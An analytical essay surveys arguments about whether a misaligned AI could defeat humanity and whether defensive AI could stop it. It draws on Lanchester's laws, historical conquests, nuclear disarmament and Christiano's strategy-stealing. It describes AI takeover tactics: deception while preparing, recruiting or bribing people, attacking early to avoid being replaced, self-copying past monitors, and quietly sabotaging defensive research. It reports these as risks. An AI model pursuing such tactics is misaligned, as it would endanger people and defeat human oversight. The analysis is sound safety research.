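Part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case is that people cannot list the AI's weapons in advance. Someone playing chess against a far stronger opponent can predict that he will lose, but not which moves will beat him, because he would have to be just as strong to foresee them. So Yudkowsky and Soares do not think the lack of a detailed account of how an AI would win counts much against their view.

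Chess understates the problem because both players know all the rules, while nobody knows all the rules by which the immune system, the brain or a large computer network works. An opponent that understood those rules better might find an attack that defenders would fail to recognise even while watching it. Money spent on defense would then achieve nothing, because it would have gone to the wrong defenses. The ten software flaws that only the AI could see were a small example of this problem.

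Zweibelson, a military theorist, imagines such a war beginning in May 2030, when an American AI takes over the country's defenses. Within twelve hours a Chinese AI treats this as a threat and responds. The two systems destroy each other without anyone seeing the fight. Within hours people have lost almost all advanced technology, and neither country knows who won. The scenario makes the idea of overwhelming superiority more concrete, but it gives no evidence that such a war is possible.

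The political scientist James Fearon criticizes this way of arguing in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He compares it to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. He argues that if an AI can have any ability that physics permits, there are infinitely many threats and no protection against them, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on such AI everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares accept something fairly close to that conclusion, since they want a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Fearon's objection shows how much follows from their premise but does not refute the premise.

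A better objection is that great ability doesn't help in a simple enough contest. A child who has learned noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent, even a far more intelligent one. Some parts of a war with an AI might be more like noughts and crosses than chess. For instance, an AI could not send a signal to a machine that had no receiver and no connection to anything else. The argument from unforeseeable weapons is strongest in biology and psychology, where the most is left to discover, and weakest where defenders can simplify the situation enough to understand all of it.

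### Conflict between species

Offense-defense theory assumes two opponents who could in principle trade places. Bostrom drops this assumption when he compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that several writers liken building such systems before anyone knows how to control them to creating a new species with superhuman intellect.

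Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their strength has not protected them. People cleared the gorillas' forests for farmland and timber without having to fight anything like a war, and the gorillas could neither understand what was happening nor organise against it. Comparing the resources needed for attack and defense in that contest would be pointless.

However, people design AI systems and run the power stations those systems depend on, whereas gorillas had no such control over human beings. Gorillas also had no warning, and they could not have used one. Bostrom himself mentions that people have the advantage of making the first move, which gorillas lacked.

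The record of other species is also more mixed than the gorilla example suggests. Rats still live in most large cities after centuries of traps and poison, because they are small, hide and breed quickly. But they have no control over how those cities are run, and few people would be content with that position for humanity. The comparison between species is fairly good evidence that a large enough gap takes control away from the weaker side, but weaker evidence that this side dies out, unless the stronger side needs its habitat or decides to remove it whatever effort that takes.

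### Numbers instead of superior intelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity without being any smarter than people. His argument rests on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it.

Karnofsky imagined a system that could do any work a person could do remotely from a computer. He assumed that training it would take 10^30 arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take 10^14 operations a second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, so the computers that trained the system could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies would equal more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces, and 5 to 10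 percent of the world's working-age population.

The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and research how to run more copies on the computers they had. Karnofsky compared them to a large population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He thought this would worry anyone, even if those people were no more intelligent than we are.

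His estimate was for a system built around 2036, and the training figure of 10^30 operations was ten times what his source expected to be available by then. That figure looks high for a system built much sooner. Performing 10^30 operations in 100 days would take about 115 million chips running at 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of the H100 that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Newer chips are faster, but 10^30 operations is still far more than any company has used to train one model.

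A million H100s could run at most 10 million of Karnofsky's copies at once. That would be about 0.2 percent of the working-age population, or one thirtieth of his total.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives a similar number of copies in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, based on the computing clusters projected for about 2027. But he expects each instance to work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At those speeds, two million instances would do as much thinking as 20 to 200 million people, which is closer to Karnofsky's total. This holds only for work that involves no waiting, and Amodei notes that the response time of the physical world may slow the instances down.

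The exact number of copies may not matter much. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that it would take so many. A few million tireless experts in hacking and finance, all working for the same end, would be a serious opponent for any government. This depends mostly on their shared goal. Karnofsky assumed that the copies would cooperate against people so that he could ask who would win. Copies that would not cooperate, or that their owners could switch off, would add nothing to the AI's strength.

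### How far skill makes up for numbers

The formula from the first section, s × A / D > r, treats skill and resources as interchangeable, an assumption that favors the AI. Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War that in some kinds of battle numbers matter much more than this formula assumes.

Suppose the AI has M fighting units, which could be drones or soldiers who take its orders, and the humans have H. Each of the AI's units destroys human units at a rate m, and each human unit destroys the AI's at a rate h. If every unit can aim at any enemy unit, then H falls at the rate m × M, and M falls at the rate h × H. A little calculus shows that the quantity

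h × H² − m × M²

stays the same from the beginning of the battle to the end. If it is positive, the AI runs out of units first, and if it is negative, the humans do. So the AI wins when m × M² is greater than h × H². This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers count twice because a larger force both fires more shots and gives the enemy more targets to get through.

The linear law applies when units can only fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass, or when both sides fire blindly into an area. In either case the constant quantity is h × H − m × M, so a side's strength is proportional to its number of units. The table shows how much more effective each of the AI's units has to be.

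| Humans' advantage in numbers | Effectiveness the AI needs, linear law | Effectiveness the AI needs, square law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 100 to 1 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1,000 to 1 | 1,000 times | 1,000,000 times |

If 100 AI units face 1,000 human units, and each AI unit is 50 times as effective as a human one, the AI wins easily under the linear law and has 80 units left. Under the square law, it loses all its units and about 700 human units survive. The square law also reverses a result from the first section, where an AI with a hundredth of the defender's resources and a skill multiplier of 400 overcame a defender's advantage of 3 to 1. Under the square law, that AI would be 25 times too weak to win even if defense had no advantage.

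The square law is the best quantitative argument for the less intelligent side. Under this law, a large enough majority can overcome a very large disadvantage in quality if all its members fight at once.

### What Lanchester's laws leave out

A clever opponent would try to keep the larger force from fighting all at once. Suppose the 100 AI units catch the 1,000 human units in ten separate groups of 100 and fight the groups one after another. Under the square law, each AI unit then needs to be only 10 times as effective as a human unit, instead of 100 times. If the humans are scattered in a hundred groups of ten, the AI needs hardly any advantage in effectiveness. An AI that could choose the time and place of every fight, or cut its opponents' communications, would get much of this benefit.

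Surprise has a similar effect. If the AI is outnumbered 10 to 1, a first strike that destroys nine tenths of the human units before they can respond makes the two sides equal in number. Deception can help the AI even more, because an AI that everyone believes is a loyal assistant loses nothing while it prepares.

Recruitment may matter most, because each person who changes sides makes one force smaller and the other larger. If the AI in the example wins over 200 of the 1,000, it has 300 against 800. If the recruits fight as well under its direction as its own units do, it now needs to be about 7 times as effective per unit, down from 100. Lanchester's equations leave all of this out because they describe two armies that can see each other and know which side they are on.

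The equations also omit factors that favour humans. They ignore reinforcements, and people own nearly all the factories. The equations treat effectiveness as a given property of each unit, but an AI steering an ordinary drone is still limited by the drone's speed and payload. An AI might be a thousand times better than people at planning and still make each machine only a few times more effective. A pathogen, however, would make the calculation irrelevant, because the number of people it could infect would not depend on how many units the AI had.

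### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued from history that the capability gap would not have to be enormous to decide the outcome. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and within about two years the Aztec empire of several million people had fallen. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and took the emperor hostage at a supposedly peaceful meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

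Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque had better weapons than their opponents, but not so much better that weapons alone can explain their victories. Albuquerque's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and gone home. He doubts that they would have conquered Mexico. He thinks they would have lacked the strategy and diplomacy that the invaders had practised elsewhere. Pizarro could learn from what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had been seizing African ports for more than a century.

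Kokotajlo concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world quickly, even with only a modest advantage, little local knowledge and constant infighting. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. If Kokotajlo is right, an AI might succeed without godlike technology if it were as cunning relative to its opponents as these men were relative to theirs. Kokotajlo added that he was not a historian and that the cases were suggestive but proved nothing about AI.

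Historians usually give a large share of the credit to local allies and disease. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors in the decisive battle, the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. The Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of their own side, and the two armies may have been about the same size. The story of 500 men against millions therefore describes only the landing. In Lanchester's terms, Cortés had recruited enough allies that he never had to offset a huge disadvantage in numbers by being hundreds of times more effective.

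Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox swept through Mexico before the final assault, though it killed many of their allies too. Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war, and the Spaniards still needed about forty years to subdue the Inca empire completely.

Kokotajlo accepts the fact about allies but not the conclusion. In a later comment on Grace's reading group, he wrote that an AI would have help too, and that its takeover might look more like a world war between human factions, one with an AI as its strategic adviser, than like robots fighting people. When critics raised the importance of disease, he limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption. He removed that limit after reading three long histories of the conquests, and in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that his overall opinion had not changed.

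Albuquerque is his best answer to the point about disease, since neither plague nor civil war helped the Portuguese. But of the three campaigns, Albuquerque's came least close to a takeover. He had the most limited aim, which was to take strategic ports rather than whole empires, and he had better ships and more support from home. Even so, he failed to take Aden in 1513, and without it Portugal could not close the Red Sea to its rivals' trade.

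A narrower version of Kokotajlo's claim holds up, and it is still uncomfortable. A small group with a moderate advantage can bring down a much larger opponent if that opponent is divided and some of its subjects want it gone. Modern states have many divisions an AI could use. Whether people would join an AI, or a human leader who was secretly following its advice, is harder to judge. Cortés's allies could not know that the Spaniards would later break their treaties and rule them too, whereas people today know that history and many already distrust AI.

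### Skill with ordinary weapons

Biddle's research on land warfare supports the claim that skill can outweigh equipment better than the conquests do, because it compares modern armies with similar weapons. In March 1918, after years of stalemate, German infantry broke through the British lines mainly by using new tactics. They kept the bombardment short to preserve surprise and sent small groups around strongpoints. In Operation Goodwood, in July 1944, the British had far more tanks than the Germans and controlled the air, but a layered German defense stopped them. Biddle attributes such results to technique, because soldiers who use cover, spread out and move in small coordinated groups are much harder to kill, even with advanced weapons.

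A superhuman AI would presumably fight with great skill. Among human armies, skill has been enough to win battles against richer opponents but has often failed to win long wars against them. Germany lost both world wars to enemies that had more people and factories and that in time learned to fight better too. An AI that wanted to rely on skill would therefore want a short war.

Biddle's finding also gives the weaker side some hope. If cover and dispersal protect soldiers from very advanced human weapons, they would probably give people some protection from AI-designed weapons too. That inference fails if the AI's weapon works in a way that people hadn't thought to protect themselves against.

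### Experiments, factories and coin flips

Even a perfect plan has to be carried out in the physical world, where thinking faster helps less. Suppose people would need ten years to develop a new weapon, six for thinking and four for experiments and construction. An AI that thinks a hundred times as fast would finish the thinking in about three weeks. If it still had to run the same experiments and build the same factories, the whole project would take just over four years, which is only about two and a half times as fast as people could do it.

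Fearon adds that building a weapon is partly a problem of organisation. Getting from a brilliant idea for a drone swarm to a factory takes many small decisions by people with conflicting interests and private information. An army then has to learn to use the drones. He expects these delays to give opponents time to respond.

An AI could shorten the four years by choosing better experiments, running many at once, or replacing some with simulations. It would also have reason to prefer attacks that required little construction, such as stealing money or breaking into computers. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which more than half gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. They also note sceptics' reply that even the best ideas have to go through procurement and production.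 A rogue AI would be in a worse position than the wider economy, because it would have to do much of its building in secret or persuade people to do it.

Some limits do not depend on time. If a general picks a route by tossing a coin in private, no amount of intelligence will let an AI predict the route before he gives the order. The coin obeys physical laws, but the AI would lack the measurements needed to apply them. For the same reason, Fearon expects that an AI could not predict next week's lottery numbers or whether one country will be at war with another years from now. A defender who randomizes the right choices therefore gives a more intelligent opponent no advantage in predicting them.

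### Disarming a nuclear power

Fearon applies these limits to an attempt to take away a nuclear state's ability to retaliate. He wrote about states that use advanced AI against each other, and says he has no considered view on AI systems with aims of their own. But he meant his argument to hold even against a superintelligence.

To disarm a country with a well-prepared nuclear force, an attacker has to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Suppose the operation has 5,000 steps that can each fail independently, and that any failure lets a weapon through. If each step works 99.9 percent of the time, the chance that they all work is less than 1 percent. If each works 99.999 percent of the time, the chance is about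 95 percent. An AI might conceivably achieve that reliability, but it would have trouble confirming this without a realistic test.

Meanwhile the defender can make the task harder with fairly simple measures:

- Disconnect the control systems from all outside networks.
- Use printed tables of random codes to confirm orders.
- Build decoys, which add to the number of targets that the attacker has to check.
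- Put missile submarines in large lakes, where the attacker's anti-submarine forces cannot reach them.

Fearon draws on Edward Geist, who argues that combining the signals from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer. Even a perfect missile shield would not solve the attacker's problem, because the defender could smuggle in small nuclear devices along the routes used for illegal drugs.

He makes an exception for an AI that could control the minds of the people in charge of the weapons. He does not know what anyone could do about that, but he considers such power fanciful and expects AI propaganda to make people more suspicious and divided rather than more obedient.

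There is a wide range of influence between ordinary propaganda and mass mind control, though, and Cortés succeeded somewhere within it. An AI would not have to convert a whole population. Disconnecting a system from the internet keeps out remote attackers, but not a technician whom the AI has bribed, blackmailed or fooled. The measures are then no longer purely technical, but they remain useful because several people who check each other's work are harder to corrupt than one.

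A misaligned AI might also accept a failure that no state could. If a state tries to disarm a nuclear power and one warhead gets through, the attacking state loses a city. An AI that did not care about cities would lose only the hardware and supplies there, and it might have enough elsewhere. It also might not try to disarm anybody. Nuclear weapons deter invasion by threatening an invader who can be located and has something to lose, so they are much less use against an epidemic whose origin nobody can trace.

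Fearon makes a good case that even a superintelligence could not count on disarming a prepared nuclear power, which removes one of the most straightforward routes to a decisive strategic advantage. But the argument depends on governments taking countermeasures in time, and it leaves open routes that bypass nuclear forces.

### Acting with less than a decisive advantage

Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, questions the assumption in much of this debate that an AI would wait until it was sure to win. If several groups are developing AI, a system that waits risks letting another one move first. It may do best to attack even when its chances are poor, if it expects them to get worse.

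An AI might have a 20 percent chance of success if it acted today and a 60 percent chance if it could wait a year without interference. But if there were an 80 percent chance that a rival would take over or its developers would replace it within that year, waiting would give it only a 12 percent chance of success (20 percent of 60 percent). An AI that cared only about succeeding would then act today, even though it would probably fail.

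An AI that fails to take over the world could still kill a great many people. Sotala therefore introduces a lower threshold, the major strategic advantage, which is enough to risk a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. He also points out that an AI might want only enough independence to protect itself from stronger AI systems it expects to come later, rather than control of the world. In one of his scenarios, several moderately capable systems turn on their makers because each fears the others, and they do enormous damage before people contain them. The disorder could make it harder for governments to cooperate, which would help the next system that escapes.

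Such an AI also needs a narrower set of abilities than the word "superintelligence" suggests. Sotala names biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation as examples of crucial capabilities, any of which might be enough even if the AI had little talent for anything else. *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter his summary introduces, holds that these capabilities could appear anywhere between today's specialised systems and full superintelligence. How capable the AI must be in a field depends on how good the world's defenses are in that field, so the cost ratio r matters here too.

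His reasoning assumes an AI that roughly understands its situation and prefers a small chance of success to continued obedience. An AI that had more modest goals or expected reasonable treatment might choose differently. But the argument does not require a large capability gap, so an AI's inability to conquer the world is not evidence that it would not try.

### The gap each argument needs

Near parity, only Karnofsky's argument implies that the AI has a good chance of outright victory, because it assumes a large number of AI copies. The argument fails if the copies do not cooperate or cannot keep control of the computers they run on. Sotala's argument applies fully here. With a gap this small, people should expect to win most of the conflicts that an impatient AI might start, though possibly with terrible losses.

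When the AI is clearly superior, the outcome depends on whether humans act together. Under the square law, a united majority of ten to one can hold off an opponent whose units are 99 times as effective, and Germany's defeats suggest that skill alone does not win a long war against richer enemies. A divided majority can lose to an opponent with a much smaller advantage, as the Aztecs did. Production delays and Fearon's countermeasures help people most at this level of superiority, because people can still work out what has happened and have time to respond.

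The arguments from unforeseeable weapons and from other species depend on an overwhelming capability gap. They are hard to answer if such a gap exists, since the AI can also consider any defense that people can name. But they do not show that such a gap will arise, how quickly it would do so, or that it would extend to every task the AI needs to do. Even a vastly superior AI would have to wait for its factories and could not predict a coin toss.

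## The view that defending AI systems decide the outcome

On a third view, the outcome depends on how much more capable the attacker is than the best defensive AI, meaning AI that acts as its operators intend and helps them resist a misaligned one. By the time a superhuman AI exists, people would probably have other AI systems to help them, but the arguments from a large capability gap mostly assume that people have only their own abilities.

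Suppose the attacker gets 400 times as much out of each unit of resources as unaided people do. If defensive AI makes people 200 times as effective, the attacker's skill multiplier s falls from 400 to 2. If the cost ratio r is 3 and both sides have equal funding, the attack now fails.

The loyal assistants that Buterin proposed in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) would narrow the gap in persuasion in the same way, since each would be only slightly less intelligent than the AI it guarded against. This depends on the difference in intelligence actually being small and on the assistant actually working for the person who relies on it.

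### The strategy-stealing assumption

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the most careful version of this view. He assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, humans with similar resources have a strategy that would gain them about as much. The name comes from a type of proof in game theory. Humans would not need to spy on the misaligned AI, because their own AI would find the strategy by the same kind of search.

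The influence has to be flexible, like money or computers, so that people can decide later what to do with it. Christiano considers this important because humans don't yet know what they want in the long run.

Suppose humans begin with 90 percent of the world's resources and a misaligned AI with 10 percent. The humans can be divided into nine groups, each with the same share as the AI. If every group can use its resources as effectively as the AI does, all ten parties are in the same position. Each can expect to end up with a tenth of the influence, so the nine human groups together can expect to keep 90 percent. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor, and his own example has 99 human groups and an AI with 1 percent. The argument applies most cleanly when the total is fixed, so that one party's gain is always another's loss.

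Gathering resources is the easiest kind of strategy to copy. If a misaligned AI makes a fortune by trading shares, an AI that serves its owners can trade the same way and pay the profits into their account. Other strategies depend on group size. A group whose members prefer to deal with each other gains more the larger it is, so only a majority can match the other side's gains by copying it.

The argument also leaves out an option that humans with 90 percent of the resources would have. Christiano points out that a large majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, without having to copy it. If the nine groups united, the AI would face an opponent with nine times its resources.

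Christiano thinks his assumption is close enough to true to reason from, though not strictly true, provided one then looks for ways it could fail. He lists eleven. Wei Dai, who wrote many of the replies, objected that "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to make true.

### Other uses for the money

An AI could devote all its resources to gaining influence, while people spend most of theirs on other things they want, such as eating well, raising children and going on holiday. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1 percent of the world's resources could end up with about 10 percent of the influence if people spent only a tenth of their resources competing for it. The effect is more serious if the AI starts with 10 percent of the resources.

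| Share of their resources that humans put into the contest | AI's share of everything put into the contest |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| A tenth | 53% |

In the last row, the humans have nine times the AI's resources and still fall slightly behind. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage, which the majority might take back, for example by taxing savers. He also thinks people can get most of what they want in the short term while still defending themselves. Governments spend a far larger share of national output on major wars than on defense in peacetime, so the last row is most plausible if people have not noticed they are in a contest.

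A difference in growth rates is more dangerous because it compounds. Christiano allows that an AI with no scruples about how it acquires resources could pull ahead of people who have such scruples. Suppose the AI starts with a ninth of the humans' resources, and its resources double every year while theirs grow by half. The AI would overtake the humans in the eighth year.

Coordination could have a similar effect. Several misaligned AIs with goals that are easy to write down might agree on a precise compromise and then act as one. Humans with 90 percent of the resources might fail to form nine coalitions that work as well. Christiano is not very worried about this, because people who want flexible resources can divide what they jointly produce and argue later about how to use it.

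### Bodies, minds and threats

Christiano's list includes O'Keefe's point that people have weaknesses an AI does not share. An AI that only wanted to make paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and an AI that served people could not make the same threat in return. The paperclip maker's dependence on machinery might offset this disadvantage. Christiano thinks people could, as a last resort, go into some kind of storage until it was safe to revive them, though most would be very unhappy with a world that made this necessary.

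If a defensive AI does whatever its owner wants, an attacker could redirect it without killing anyone, by changing what the owner wants. People could protect themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions. Christiano expects them to find this harder to accept than physical isolation, since it would cut them off from everyone they know.

Some causes may also be easier to argue for than others. Christiano's example is a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible. If that were easier to argue for than the complicated mixture of things most people care about, its supporters could win converts in a way their opponents could not copy. A loyal assistant that detects lies would be of limited help, because the arguments might not contain any lies.

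Recklessness is another strategy that people could not safely copy. An AI that didn't care whether the world survived could use productive but risky technologies, or threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. Christiano doesn't consider accidental extinction a major part of the problem, since causing extinction deliberately seems much easier. He is less sure about the threats.

His remaining items, such as the drift of values from one generation to the next and institutions that come to serve their own ends, matter less in a war.

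### Strategies that people cannot follow

Dai's main objection was that deferring to people could put their own AI at a disadvantage. For safety, people would want an AI that accepts correction and respects their judgment, but their judgment can be wrong. For example, they might reject a good strategy because it is too subtle for them to understand. An AI that went along with this mistake would lose ground to one that didn't have to consult anyone.

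Christiano answered that people could give their AI broad instructions. They could ask it to make money and ensure that they stayed in control of the company and its profits, without having to tell it to start a car company. The AI could then use everything it knew about business. Dai and another commenter, Issa Rice, were still confused about exactly what such an AI would do, and Dai pointed out that some of Christiano's earlier designs followed much narrower wishes.

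The faster an attack moves, the more control defenders have to give up over their own AI to keep pace. Suppose a defensive AI proposes 1,000 countermeasures an hour and its operators can review ten. Either the other 990 wait or the AI carries them out without review. Operators can review whole categories of action instead, or use other AI systems to help them check, but then they have to trust those systems.

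### Whether the defenders are trustworthy

Christiano considers misalignment, where AI doesn't pursue the goals people intend, the most important way his assumption could fail. If every capable AI turned out to pursue making paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for people who wanted paperclips. He also worries that people will hand their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

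Kokotajlo objected that Buterin's loyal assistants would be as untrustworthy as the system they were supposed to guard against, because in the worse ending of *AI 2027* nobody ever learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. Eli Lifland replied that being able to tell whether an AI is aligned may matter more than being able to build an aligned one. A misaligned AI would then have to keep people from discovering a reliable test, which Lifland thinks a superintelligence could probably do but a somewhat weaker system might not.

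The chance that at least one of many AI developers builds an aligned system depends on how independent their failures are. Suppose there are five leading systems and each has an 80 percent chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one system is aligned is 67 percent. If all five share the same flaw or none does, it is 20 percent. Abram Demski, another commenter on the exchange, argued that even thousands of companies would train their systems with similar methods and data. If so, the chance is probably closer to 20 percent. People would also have to know which system was aligned.

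Lukas Finnveden thought that if several superintelligences were misaligned and none was aligned, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would all side with each other when any one of them could report the rest to humans. The answer depends on what humans could credibly offer an AI that informed on the others.

Demski observed that if all the best AI systems were allied, they would also be developing the air filters, vaccines and secure software that people were counting on. If these systems were treacherous, they would not have to attack, because they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or build a poor version of it.

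Davidson proposed a test in which a company asks its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately asks human experts for theirs. If the experts come up with an excellent idea that the AI missed, the company has some evidence of sabotage and can train the AI not to hold back.

Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the evidence meant, and compared the situation to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Outside experts could draw up ten reforms to keep the company from gathering too much power, and he expects it would be carrying out few or none of them. Yet nobody treats this as proof of bad intentions, because reasonable people disagree about what the company should do. Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff has more power over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI, and Kokotajlo accepted this for a company united in distrusting its AI. The test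 therefore works best for people who are already suspicious, and it works only for ideas that human experts can have.

Buterin concluded that concentrating AI in one trusted project is dangerous, since nobody would be left to resist if that project's AI turned out to be misaligned. He favors spreading capable AI widely enough to maintain a balance of power. Davidson likewise thought there would be more hope if even one company solved alignment, and saw this as a reason not to merge the companies. But more developers also mean more chances for somebody to build a dangerous system, and Yonathan Arbel noted that users already strip the safeguards from many openly released models.

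### A slow build-up or an early attack

How much defensive AI can help also depends on how the attack begins. Otto Barten and Sammy Martin describe two scenarios in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (2025).

In the slower scenario, companies and governments give a misaligned AI more and more work. It hides its aims and makes itself hard to do without, while directing the construction of automated factories and robots. When it is ready, it attacks suddenly, perhaps with tailored diseases or a large robot force, and disables the human chain of command.

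In the other scenario, a weaker system attacks during or shortly after its development. It might be superhuman at hacking but no better than people at long-term planning. After escaping from the laboratory, it could attack power, finance and communications, try to sabotage nuclear reactors, or blackmail people into making a known pathogen. Its immediate aim would be to cause enough chaos that it could survive while it paid or coerced people to build it robots.

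Barten and Martin, like Sotala, think that an AI expecting its developers to replace it might attempt such an attack even if doing so looks irrational. An AI might also attack because it overestimates its chances.

Defensive AI has much better prospects against the early attack than in the slow scenario, where the misaligned AI may be running the defenses itself. In the early attack, the attacker is not far ahead, people know fairly soon that something is wrong, and many defenses against ordinary hackers and epidemics still apply.

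Barten and Martin illustrate their hopes with an invented logistics AI called LogiCore-7. It passes every safety test, then secretly copies itself onto other machines and breaks into warehouse control systems. Security software run by a separate organisation notices unusual encrypted traffic, and another monitor detects excessive computing use. Other AI tools combine the two warnings, and human operators disconnect the system before it goes further. The story shows how overlapping defenses with different weaknesses could work, but it depends on the attacker leaving traces and not having corrupted the monitors or learned to fool them.

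### A defender that has to obey the law

Even a perfectly loyal AI would fight under restrictions that its opponent ignored. Barten and Martin argue that defensive AI belongs to people or organisations that are liable for what it does. A rogue AI can spread to any server it can break into, pay helpers with stolen money and deceive anyone useful to it. Operating legally also gives defenders advantages, such as public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities, but whether these outweigh the rogue AI's advantages is uncertain.

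They describe five legal forms that defensive AI could take.

| Form | What it could do | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Security company | Protect its clients' systems | Has few powers outside those systems |
| Police | Act against lawbreakers on its state's territory | Cannot act before a crime or across the border |
| Army | Act abroad under the law of war | Other states may treat its actions as war |
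| Security service | Act secretly at home or abroad | Discovery could escalate a conflict |
| Sovereign | Use all the powers of the state | People might have to give it a democratic mandate |

The consent of an AI's owner also matters. A company that loses control of its AI can invite others to help shut it down. But some owners might not see their AI as a threat, and a few might want it to take over because they think it would govern better. Defenders would then have to wait for the AI to break a law. If it gained power through legal purchases, contracts and persuasion, they might never have grounds to act.

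Governments could pass more permissive laws for defensive AI. Barten and Martin warn that such laws might threaten citizens, and that few voters would support them without first understanding the danger from misaligned AI. But once an attack is obvious, governments can declare emergencies and requisition equipment. The legal asymmetry is therefore most harmful during a slow build-up, before anyone has established that there is an enemy.

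On the forum LessWrong, Ben Pace complained that much of their report read like the work of a language model, an impression he also got from automatic detectors. Barten replied that AI had helped with some of the writing and ideas, that about half the text involved no AI, and that he and Martin had heavily edited the text and vouched for it. He thought it fitting to use AI for research on using AI defensively. Seth Herd answered that whether future AI can prevent a takeover has little to do with whether current models should help people write and think. Herd found the report long and vague for the number of ideas in it, but still recommended it because the subject was important and neglected.

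The legal argument holds up regardless of who drafted it, because readers can check each step. The estimates of which side has the advantage in biology, computer security and other fields are much weaker, and Barten and Martin call them speculative. They also write that offense has often won because defenders must protect many places while an attacker needs to succeed only once. This conflicts with Lohn's reading of military history.

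### What people would have to permit

Herd directed Barten and Martin to an earlier analysis, Steven Byrnes's *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Byrnes supposes that careful people have already built powerful AI that does what they ask, and considers whether it could protect the world from a system that someone less careful builds later. He is pessimistic, partly because careful people may refuse to authorise the measures that would work.

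Suppose a company asks its AI how to prevent anyone from ever releasing a rogue AI. The AI might propose breaking into the world's data centres and disabling every chip that could run one. A responsible company would refuse, because this would be illegal, look like an act of war and harm millions of innocent people. The AI could then suggest acceptable measures, such as repairing software and warning governments, but these might not be enough.

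Hardening everything in advance is difficult because defenders rarely own what they need to protect. A company can secure its own servers, but it can't make a foreign power station install an update or a hospital replace its ventilation. If an attack in one place threatened everyone, the least cooperative owner could undo much of the others' work.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Herd considers them the greatest danger and credits Byrnes with examining in some depth how to defend against their misuse. An AI that could deceive one nuclear power into firing at another would need no weapons of its own. Defensive AI could help detect a false warning, but only governments can decide how quickly their missiles are ready to launch, or let an outside system inspect their command networks.

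Herd thinks defenses like Buterin's could hold against AI of roughly human ability but not against a system that invents and plans at a superhuman level. He expects them to provide months or years of extra safety. In the long run, he expects that people will have to either prevent such AI from spreading or let one well-intentioned group take control. He bases this on general reasoning and acknowledges that his analysis is brief.

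### How much of a lead is too much

Even loyal defensive AI with permission to act could arrive too late. Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose if their aligned AI were six months behind a misaligned superintelligence. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader even while AI was improving very rapidly. But at least one of them would need an aligned system, and he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back more than three months.

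The same lead in time can produce very different gaps in capability. If the defenders' AI follows the same path as the attacker's a few months later, the skill multiplier s depends on how quickly ability doubles.

| Time for ability to double | s after a 3-month lead | s after a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

With r = 3 and equal resources, defenders survive every case in the first two rows and lose both cases in the last row. Slower progress therefore helps even if the defenders never catch up.

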